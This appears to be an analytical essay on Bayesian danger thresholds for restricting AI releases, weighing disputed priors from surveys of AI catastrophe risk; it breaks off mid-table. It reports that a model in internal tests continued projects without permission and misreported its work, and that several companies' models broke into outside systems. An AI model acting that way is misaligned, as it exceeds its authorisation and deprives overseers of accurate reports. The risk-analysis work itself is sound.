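# Setting danger thresholds for AI when the prior probability of danger is disputed

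## What a danger threshold is and where the prior enters it

A danger threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is the strength of evidence of danger above which a developer or regulator restricts an AI system. Below the threshold, the system is allowed to go ahead. Test results alone can't determine where to set the threshold, because the right level also depends on how probable danger was before the tests (the prior probability). Experts dispute this probability, and published estimates of the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe range from below 1% to above 50%.

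OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI had to weigh persistence on difficult tasks against staying within authorisation, and it shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

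Both sides of the trade-off can have serious consequences. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the other side, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff at both companies who doubt that some models should ever be released. Regulators may soon face the same choice. A California report of 16 November 2026 proposes letting state officials halt a model immediately on "compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat", in the words of UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal has no legal force yet, and it does not specify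 how strong evidence must be to count as compelling.

### The rule

In the simplest model of the decision, the system is either dangerous or safe, and the decision-maker either restricts it or proceeds. The two possible errors are a miss, which is proceeding with a dangerous system, and a false alarm, which is restricting a safe one. The loss ratio, k, is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, so someone with k = 100 considers one miss as bad as a hundred false alarms. The model assumes that correct decisions carry no loss.

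The prior, p, is the probability that the system is dangerous before the decision-maker takes the evidence at hand into account. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence: how many times more probable the result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose that 60% of dangerous systems would fail a certain test, and 12% of safe ones. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 60/12, or 5, and a pass has a ratio of 40/88, or about 0.45. The posterior, P, is the probability of danger once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem connects these quantities most simply through odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

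P/(1 − P) = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

Now let a false alarm cost one unit and a miss k units. Proceeding has an expected cost of k × P, since the loss comes only if the system is dangerous. Restricting has an expected cost of 1 − P. Restricting is therefore cheaper when 1 − P is less than k × P, which rearranges to:

restrict when P > 1/(1 + k)

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability, at which the two actions cost the same in expectation. Substituting the odds formula turns this into a condition on the evidence:

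restrict when likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/(k × p)

This second right-hand side is the evidence threshold. It depends only on the product of the cost ratio k and the prior odds of danger, so halving either one moves the threshold by the same amount.

Neither formula is specific to AI. Doctors have long had the break-even probability as a guide to whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Clinical practice roughly follows the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty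 before starting chemotherapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the calculated thresholds often look implausible beside what doctors actually do, so the formula is a standard for making decisions rather than a good description of how people make them.

### A worked case

With a prior of 3% and a cost ratio of 100, the break-even probability is 1/101, or about 1%. The prior is three times that, so before any testing, restricting has an expected cost of 0.97 units and proceeding has an expected cost of 3. The evidence threshold is 0.97/(100 × 0.03), or about 0.32. A threshold below 1 means the evidence must favor safety, here by a factor of about three, before proceeding has the lower expected cost.

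The test described above would not change the decision here, because the decision-maker restricts either way. A failure raises the posterior to about 13%, and a pass lowers it only to 1.4%, which is still above break-even. A restriction can therefore make sense without a bad test result. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk, and that position is coherent for anyone whose prior exceeds the break-even probability.

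Logarithms simplify the arithmetic. The log-odds of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale the prior, the evidence and the cost ratio add together, and the rule is to restrict when their sum is above zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds. A 3% prior contributes −5.0 bits and a cost ratio of 100 contributes +6.6, for a sum of +1.6. The rule therefore calls for restriction unless there are at least 1.6 bits of evidence of safety.

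*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same evidence threshold for AI releases and calculates how much evidence a test provides when the model produces no harmful output. Its main example compares a model that gives harmful output at some elevated rate with one that does so half as often. AdvBench is a public set of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If the elevated rate is 1%, producing no harmful output on AdvBench provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, which is enough to proceed in the worked case. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the same result provides under 0.4 bits, and the decision-maker should still restrict.

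The first of those verdicts is fragile because benchmark prompts come in families built from common templates, and answers within a family tend to go the same way. In Kaur's illustration, each family has 25 prompts and a modest internal correlation of 0.1, which cuts the effective number of prompts to 29% of the nominal count. As a rough approximation, this reduces 3.8 bits to 1.1, which is no longer enough. The prior matters about as much as the test design. Kaur calculates that a regulator with k = 100 who starts from even odds needs 915 independent clean prompts at the 1% rate. From a prior of 3%, about 225 would be enough.

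In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) complain that philosophers who write about the consequences of scientific error have mostly overlooked this dependence on the prior. In their tuberculosis example, they always treat a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false positive and change only how common the disease is. The evidence threshold is 5.00 at a United States prevalence of 0.05%, 2.12 at Romania's 0.12% and 0.28 in Lusaka province, Zambia, at 0.87%. With the same fairly weak test, the best cut-off would flag 1.6% of healthy people in the United States and 78% in Lusaka. Nobody has a count of dangerous AI systems comparable to epidemiologists' counts of tuberculosis cases.

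Even if a developer states no prior, its cut-off will correspond to one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies did not seem to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and that those with thresholds defined them by what a model can do. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such capability limits can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a cut-off to the assumptions that would justify it. A developer who restricts only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 5 is acting as though the cost ratio k times the prior odds were 0.2. A prior of 3% with a cost ratio of 6.5 would justify that cut-off, as would a prior of 0.2% with a cost ratio of 100, though the developer may have had neither pair in mind.

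### Three quantities that share one name

People use "the prior on AI danger" to mean at least three things. One is a forecast of the chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe by some date, often the end of the century. Another is the chance that a given system is dangerous. A third is how much a particular action, such as delaying a release, changes the risk. Most published figures are forecasts, but applying most thresholds requires the probability for the system or the effect of the action, and neither can be read directly from a forecast.

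In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues distinguish the chance that a patient has a disease, the chance of a bad outcome without treatment, and the share of that risk that treatment removes. They also warn against counting the outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the costs. The same error is easy to make with AI. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of having some dangerous capability, a system with that capability has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If "dangerous" means having the capability, the prior is 3%, the expected cost of a miss is 100 times that of a false alarm, and the evidence threshold is 0.32. If "dangerous" means that the system would cause the catastrophe, the prior is 0.03%, the cost ratio is 10,000, and the threshold is 0.33, nearly the same. Pairing the 0.03% prior with the cost ratio of 100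 mixes the two definitions and gives a threshold of about 33, which is about 100 times too high.

The cost of a miss depends on how much damage a restriction would prevent. In the general form of the rule, which TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* sets out with four separate costs, it is the cost of proceeding with a dangerous system minus the cost of restricting it. If restriction prevents all of the damage, the subtraction changes nothing. If it prevents only a tenth, perhaps because a competitor will soon release something similar, a cost ratio of 100 shrinks to 10. The break-even probability then rises from 1% to 9%. At a 3% prior, the evidence threshold rises from 0.32 to 3.2, so without further evidence the rule no longer favors restricting. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei has argued against a halt to AI development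 partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. His argument can be read as a claim about how much danger a halt would remove, which someone can accept while still assigning a high probability to catastrophe.

### From a century to a single release

Converting a forecast of catastrophe into a probability for one system requires an assumption about how many systems share the risk. Suppose the total chance of catastrophe is T, and each of n releases independently has the same chance q of causing it. The chance that all n releases are safe is then (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − T gives q = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n). With 100 releases, a 3% forecast becomes about 0.03% per release, and a 50% forecast about 0.7%.

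| Forecast for the century | Each of 100 independent releases | Each of 10 independent releases | Every release, if one shared flaw decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 50% |

At these values, a cost ratio of 100 would not justify restricting an untested system, even for the person whose forecast is 50%. But a ratio of 100 is hard to defend if "dangerous" means causing a worldwide catastrophe. Restricting a system without any evidence requires a cost ratio above about 144 for someone with the 50% forecast and above about 3,300 for someone with the 3% forecast. Whether the two agree in practice depends heavily on how much worse each thinks a catastrophe is than a delay.

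The number of releases is a guess, and the releases probably aren't equally risky. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that the risks could come largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. In that case, the column for ten releases would be more accurate.

Independence between systems is the less plausible assumption. Developers use similar training methods and tests, so a flaw in one system may be present in others. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. At least Meta's and Google's cases happened during cybersecurity testing. The disclosure dates make the incidents look somewhat more clustered than they were. Google's took place in May and were disclosed after a newspaper's inquiry, while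 Anthropic found three by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but similar failures at four companies fit poorly with the assumption that the systems' risks are independent. The incidents during testing also show that harm can occur before a release, so counting only releases leaves out some of the risky decisions.

Shared causes can change the result a great deal. In the extreme case, a single flaw that is either in every system or in none determines the outcome of every release. The first release then carries the whole 3% risk, and if it goes safely, the later ones carry none. Whatever the dependence between releases, if 100 releases have equal risk and the total risk is 3%, the risk of each must be between 0.03% and 3%.

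In an intermediate case, there might be a 6% chance that everyone's training methods share a flaw. With the flaw, the 100 releases together have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and without it they have none. The total risk is again 3%, and each release starts at about 0.04%, only slightly more than under independence. If investigators then discover the flaw, the risk for every remaining release rises to about 0.7%. Evidence about one developer's system is therefore evidence about all of them, which the simple conversion does not account for.

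Because the conversion requires so many guesses, later sections use published figures directly as priors in the two-action case, to illustrate how the decision depends on the prior. In those sections, a figure of 3% means a 3% chance that the system under consideration is dangerous, even where the forecaster was estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a century.

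## What the published probabilities of AI catastrophe measure

The 3% prior in the worked case matches AI experts' median estimate, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38% in the same tournament. Later surveys have produced medians of 5%, 10% and 25%. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differences in the questions people were answering.

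*Forecasting Existential Risk* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, reports the tournament and was published by the Forecasting Research Institute. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. The Hungarian news outlet Portfolio summarises the next one, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, polled their attendees. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9 of the institute's recurring panel survey.

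| Source | Date of survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | June–October 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
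| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% (19.4%) |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause the same outcome | Within 100 years | 5% (14.4%) |
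| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | AI advances cause the same outcome | None | 10% (18.3%) |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unspecified | 2100 | 25% (34%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
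| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters; public | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62%; 70%; 35% |

These events overlap but are not the same. If AI systems took permanent control and nobody died, that would count for AI Impacts but not for the tournament or the panel. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic that killed a billion people, and humanity recovered, that would count for the panel but not for AI Impacts. The tournament's results suggest how much the definition matters, because the same people forecast both extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median was nearly six times as high for the second event as for extinction, and the experts' was four times as high. The two groups' medians for extinction differed by a factor of about eight, so the choice of event affected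 the estimates almost as much as the choice of forecaster.

The summit's question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. It did not mention AI, although attendees probably had AI mostly in mind. One attendee put extinction below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. The answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more. The organisers invited people who work on reducing existential risk and published answers only from those who consented, so the 25% median comes from a group that mostly already believed the risk was serious.

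### The 2022 tournament and the later panel

Karger and colleagues recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants therefore had repeated chances to persuade the other group or change their own minds.

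The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about that year. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and for persuasive written explanations. For the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other superforecasters and experts will answer and earn more the closer they come. This gives participants a reason to think hard about distant questions, but it rewards them for predicting other people's opinions, which is useful only to the extent that those opinions are accurate.

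After months of discussion, the median AI expert still gave extinction a probability about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Karger and colleagues called the groups' failure to persuade each other a leading puzzle for further research. Individual estimates differed much more than the two medians did. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for AI extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

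By 2025 enough of the short-range questions had resolved for the institute to score them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. People with better short-range scores did not lean consistently towards high or low estimates of long-range risk, so the scores don't show which group to believe about 2100. They do give a reason to doubt a low estimate if the forecaster reached it by expecting slow progress in AI.

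Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shows that dependence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the risk under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress.

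The experts' 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who held the median views and considered them equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Someone who gave rapid progress one chance in ten would put it at 2.8%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still publish figures that differ by about a factor of two.

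In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Such an event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters' low figures in 2022 were for extinction, a far more extreme outcome, so they don't show that the group thinks AI is harmless.

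### What wording and averages do to the survey figures

The AI Impacts surveys allow a cleaner test of how wording affects answers, because the organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. In 2023, about half the respondents gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter gave a probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause that outcome. The remaining quarter answered the first version with a deadline of 100 years. The median was 5% for the first version, 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the version with the deadline.

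The version of the question with the highest median describes the narrowest event. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. A plausible explanation is that people find a disaster easier to imagine when the question names its cause. Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years when asked for the year matching a given probability, and in 34 years when asked for the probability for a given year.

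The doubling from 5% to 10% still makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose 6%, 7% or 8%. The median is 10% only if at least half the answers are 10% or higher. Across the versions of the question asked in 2023, between 38% and 51% of answers were that high, so a modest shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean for the loss-of-control version was only about a fifth higher than the mean for the general version.

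Researchers' concern probably grew between the two surveys, but it probably did not double. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10% when all three versions of the question are combined, which is barely enough for a median of 10%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the probability for someone who picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's view. The odds at the mean of 16.2% are 3.7 times the odds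 at the median of 5%, so using the mean instead of the median divides the evidence threshold by 3.7.

Rounding creates a harder problem at the bottom of the scale. Someone who thinks a danger is remote may write 1% or 5% without meaning the number literally. When Karger and his colleagues showed members of the public examples of very rare events and let them answer in odds, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from a few percent to far below one in a million. The drop might be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to small numbers. Still, when a survey invites answers in whole percentages, readers can't tell whether 1% is a considered estimate or just means "unlikely".

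Kauk also asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk considers it likely that the models are repeating material from their training data, including the published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

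Headlines have also changed the event that a probability refers to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers' median of 5% was for extinction or disempowerment, so their median for extinction alone could be lower.

### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. In December 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% responded. Grace defends the survey's methods in *FAQ*, pointing out that such rates are normal: one review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and a rate of around 10% is expected for invitation lists above 20,000. A low response rate distorts the results only if respondents hold different views from non-respondents.

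Committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the headline figure. The 2023 survey invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Only about 10% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the topic little or very little thought. These checks are less informative about researchers who ignore every survey, who make up most of the profession.

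Grace also calculated how much dropouts could have skewed the median. Even if the least concerned 5% had left before the end and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This is partly another effect of round numbers, since so many people answered 5% that losing a few answers from one side does not change the median.

The known gaps in the sample bias its results in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher risk estimates. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

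Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A person can consistently assign 5% to a catastrophe and worry more about misinformation, so the two results are compatible. But the two kinds of question, taken separately, give quite different impressions of what AI researchers believe.

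### Statements by individuals

Individual estimates became more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Hubinger was speaking for himself, not the company, and later said that the risk from current models was low.

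The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) misstates the deadline as "this decade", which would leave about four years. The article itself correctly says the next ten years. Hubinger's figure looks like the 10% that the panel's median expert gives under rapid progress, but he is considerably more pessimistic, because his figure is for the death of everyone and his deadline is more than 60 years earlier.

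Several others gave similar or higher figures:

- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites.
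- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Other prominent people are less exact. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), which a decision-maker could read as 1% or 30%.

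At the other end, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is usually quoted as putting the risk below 0.01%, lower than the risk from an asteroid. There are fewer public statements at this end. People who consider the danger negligible have less reason to publish a number, and journalists have less reason to ask for one.

Collections of such statements can't show how common a view is. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented. The individual figures show how far apart informed people can be, but the surveys are a better guide to how many hold each view. Whether any of these figures deserves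 weight as a prior is a separate question.

### Forecasts that already assume a response

A forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent it. Forecasters in Wave 9 disagreed partly because some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Many of the low figures may therefore come from people who expect restrictions to work.

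Researchers can instead specify the response to AI risks in the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's results in between. In one of its scenarios, "Pragmatic Mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts against AI risks. Respondents rated severity on levels that covered physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and harm to rights or democracy, so the results concern much more than mass death. The sample has the usual limits. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 20% completed the survey, and the other 109 participants came through self-nomination and professional networks, where no response rate is available.

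Williams's 70%, by contrast, assumes that nobody regulates or slows down. Whether or not the number is right, this is the type of forecast a regulator needs when deciding whether to act. Using a forecast that already allows for regulation would count the regulator's own action twice. Suppose a forecaster believes that a system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if nobody intervenes, but expects regulators to prevent three in four such disasters, so she publishes a figure of 5%. A regulator with a cost ratio of 10 who takes 5% as the prior has an evidence threshold of 1.9, and without further evidence lets the system proceed. With the 20% that applies if the regulator does nothing, the threshold is 0.4 and the regulator should restrict the system. The 5% is accurate only if regulators don't use it as a reason not to act.

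## How the threshold moves as the prior changes

The evidence threshold is (1 − p)/(k × p), so it depends on which published estimate a decision-maker uses as the prior. The table below covers three cost ratios and four priors. The priors are 0.38% and 3%, the medians for superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament; 10%, the median from the latest survey of AI researchers; and 50%, roughly Geoffrey Irving's figure. Other well-known estimates fall within this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as giving 20%.

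| Prior | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 26 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 3% | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A threshold above 1 means proceeding unless the evidence points to danger, and one below 1 means restricting unless the evidence is reassuring. At k = 100, someone with the 0.38% prior lets the system go ahead until a result is 2.6 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The 3% prior gives a threshold of 0.32, as in the earlier worked case, so someone with that prior restricts from the start. With a 10% prior, a result must be 11 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one to justify proceeding. With a 50% prior, it must be 100 times as probable.

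The threshold also limits how often evidence will be misleading. Any result above a threshold of 26 is at least 26 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so safe systems can produce such results at most 1/26 of the time, or 3.8%. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives this limit for any decision between two hypotheses. Similarly, a decision-maker who proceeds only when the likelihood ratio is below 0.01 will let through at most 1% of dangerous systems, whatever the test. With a threshold of 0.32, the limit is 32%. These limits assume that the likelihood ratios are correct.

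### The width of the disputed band

When several priors are credible, there is a range of evidence for which some of them favor restricting and others favor proceeding. This range is the disputed band. To find its width, take the logarithm of the evidence threshold:

log(threshold) = −log-odds(p) − log(k)

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) uses the same formula for software that recognises speakers by their voices. The threshold falls as p rises, so the lowest and highest credible priors give the full range of thresholds, and the priors in between can be ignored. This is a simple case of a general result about credal sets, the sets of probabilities that a decision-maker treats as credible. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes that the extreme members of a credal set are enough to find the highest and lowest posterior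 probabilities.

The width of the band is the difference between the two extreme thresholds:

width = [−log-odds(lowest p) − log(k)] − [−log-odds(highest p) − log(k)]
= log-odds(highest p) − log-odds(lowest p)

On a logarithmic scale, the disputed band is as wide as the gap in log-odds between the highest and lowest prior. Changing the cost ratio k moves the band up or down but doesn't change its width. The gap is 8.0 bits (a factor of about 262) for priors from 0.38% to 50%, and 3.0 bits (a factor of about 8) for priors from 0.38% to 3%. In the table, the band for all four priors runs from 0.1 to 26 at k = 10, from 0.01 to 2.6 at k = 100, and from 0.001 to 0.26 at k = 1,000.

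Gaps in percentage points are therefore a poor guide to how much a disagreement matters. The Forecasting Research Institute said, when it announced the tournament's results, that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war. According to figures quoted in the discussion below the announcement, the median probability of extinction by nuclear war was 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for experts. That gap is less than half a percentage point, but the disputed band spans a factor of about 7.5, nearly as wide as the factor of 8 for AI.

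Small changes at the low end of the range of priors widen the band more than large changes at the high end. In a worked example cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project puts the probability of an irreversible loss of control at 75% if AI development goes ahead at full speed. Raising the top of the range from 50% to that figure widens the band by a factor of 3. Lowering the bottom from 0.38% to 0.01%, the figure people usually attribute to Yann LeCun, widens it by a factor of 38. A prior of exactly zero, which seven tournament participants gave for AI extinction, makes the band infinitely wide, because no evidence could persuade someone with that prior to restrict.

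### Where the prior makes no difference

Outside the disputed band, every credible prior leads to the same action. These prior-insensitive regions are easy to find because k and the likelihood ratio affect the decision only through their product. Rearranging the rule gives:

restrict when k × likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the odds against danger, which are 262 to 1 for a prior of 0.38%, 32 to 1 for 3%, 9 to 1 for 10% and 1 to 1 for 50%. People with these priors all restrict if the product on the left is above 262, all proceed if it is below 1, and disagree if it is in between.

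An untested system has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the product is k. The four priors then lead to different decisions only if k is between 1 and about 262. At k = 1,000 everyone restricts, and at k = 0.5, where a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, everyone proceeds. Evidence shifts this range. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 5, people disagree only if k is between 0.2 and 52, so at k = 100 they would all restrict. After a reassuring result with a ratio of 0.1, they disagree only if k is between 10 and about 2,600.

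On a chart with the cost ratio k on the horizontal axis and the likelihood ratio on the vertical axis, both on the same logarithmic scale, each prior is a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. Anyone with that prior restricts in cases above the line and proceeds in cases below it. Of the four lines, the one for a prior of 0.38% is the highest and the one for 50% is the lowest, and the strip between them is the disputed band. Everyone restricts above the band and proceeds below it. Untested systems lie on the horizontal line at a likelihood ratio of 1, which crosses the four sloping lines at cost ratios of 1, 9, 32 and 262.

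Brümmer and de Villiers reduce the prior and the costs to a single number in a slightly different way. Their "effective prior" is the probability that would justify the same threshold if both errors were equally bad:

effective prior = (k × p)/(k × p + 1 − p)

At k = 100, a prior of 0.38% becomes an effective prior of 28%, 3% becomes 76%, 10% becomes 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. Without further evidence, anyone whose effective prior is above 50% should restrict.

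The effective prior also lets evaluators judge a test across many thresholds instead of just one. In engineering, costs and priors are usually educated guesses, according to *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016), so engineers commonly calculate the likelihood ratio separately and leave the threshold adjustable. If an AI developer published likelihood ratios from its safety tests instead of only a "pass", readers with different priors could reach their own decisions.

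### How strong a test must be to settle the disagreement

Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous systems (its sensitivity). Its false-positive rate is the share of safe systems it flags. These two rates give the following likelihood ratios for a positive result (a flag) and a negative result (no flag).

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio, positive result | Likelihood ratio, negative result | Positive ratio divided by negative ratio |
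|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.101 | 891 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.105 | 171 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.111 | 81 |

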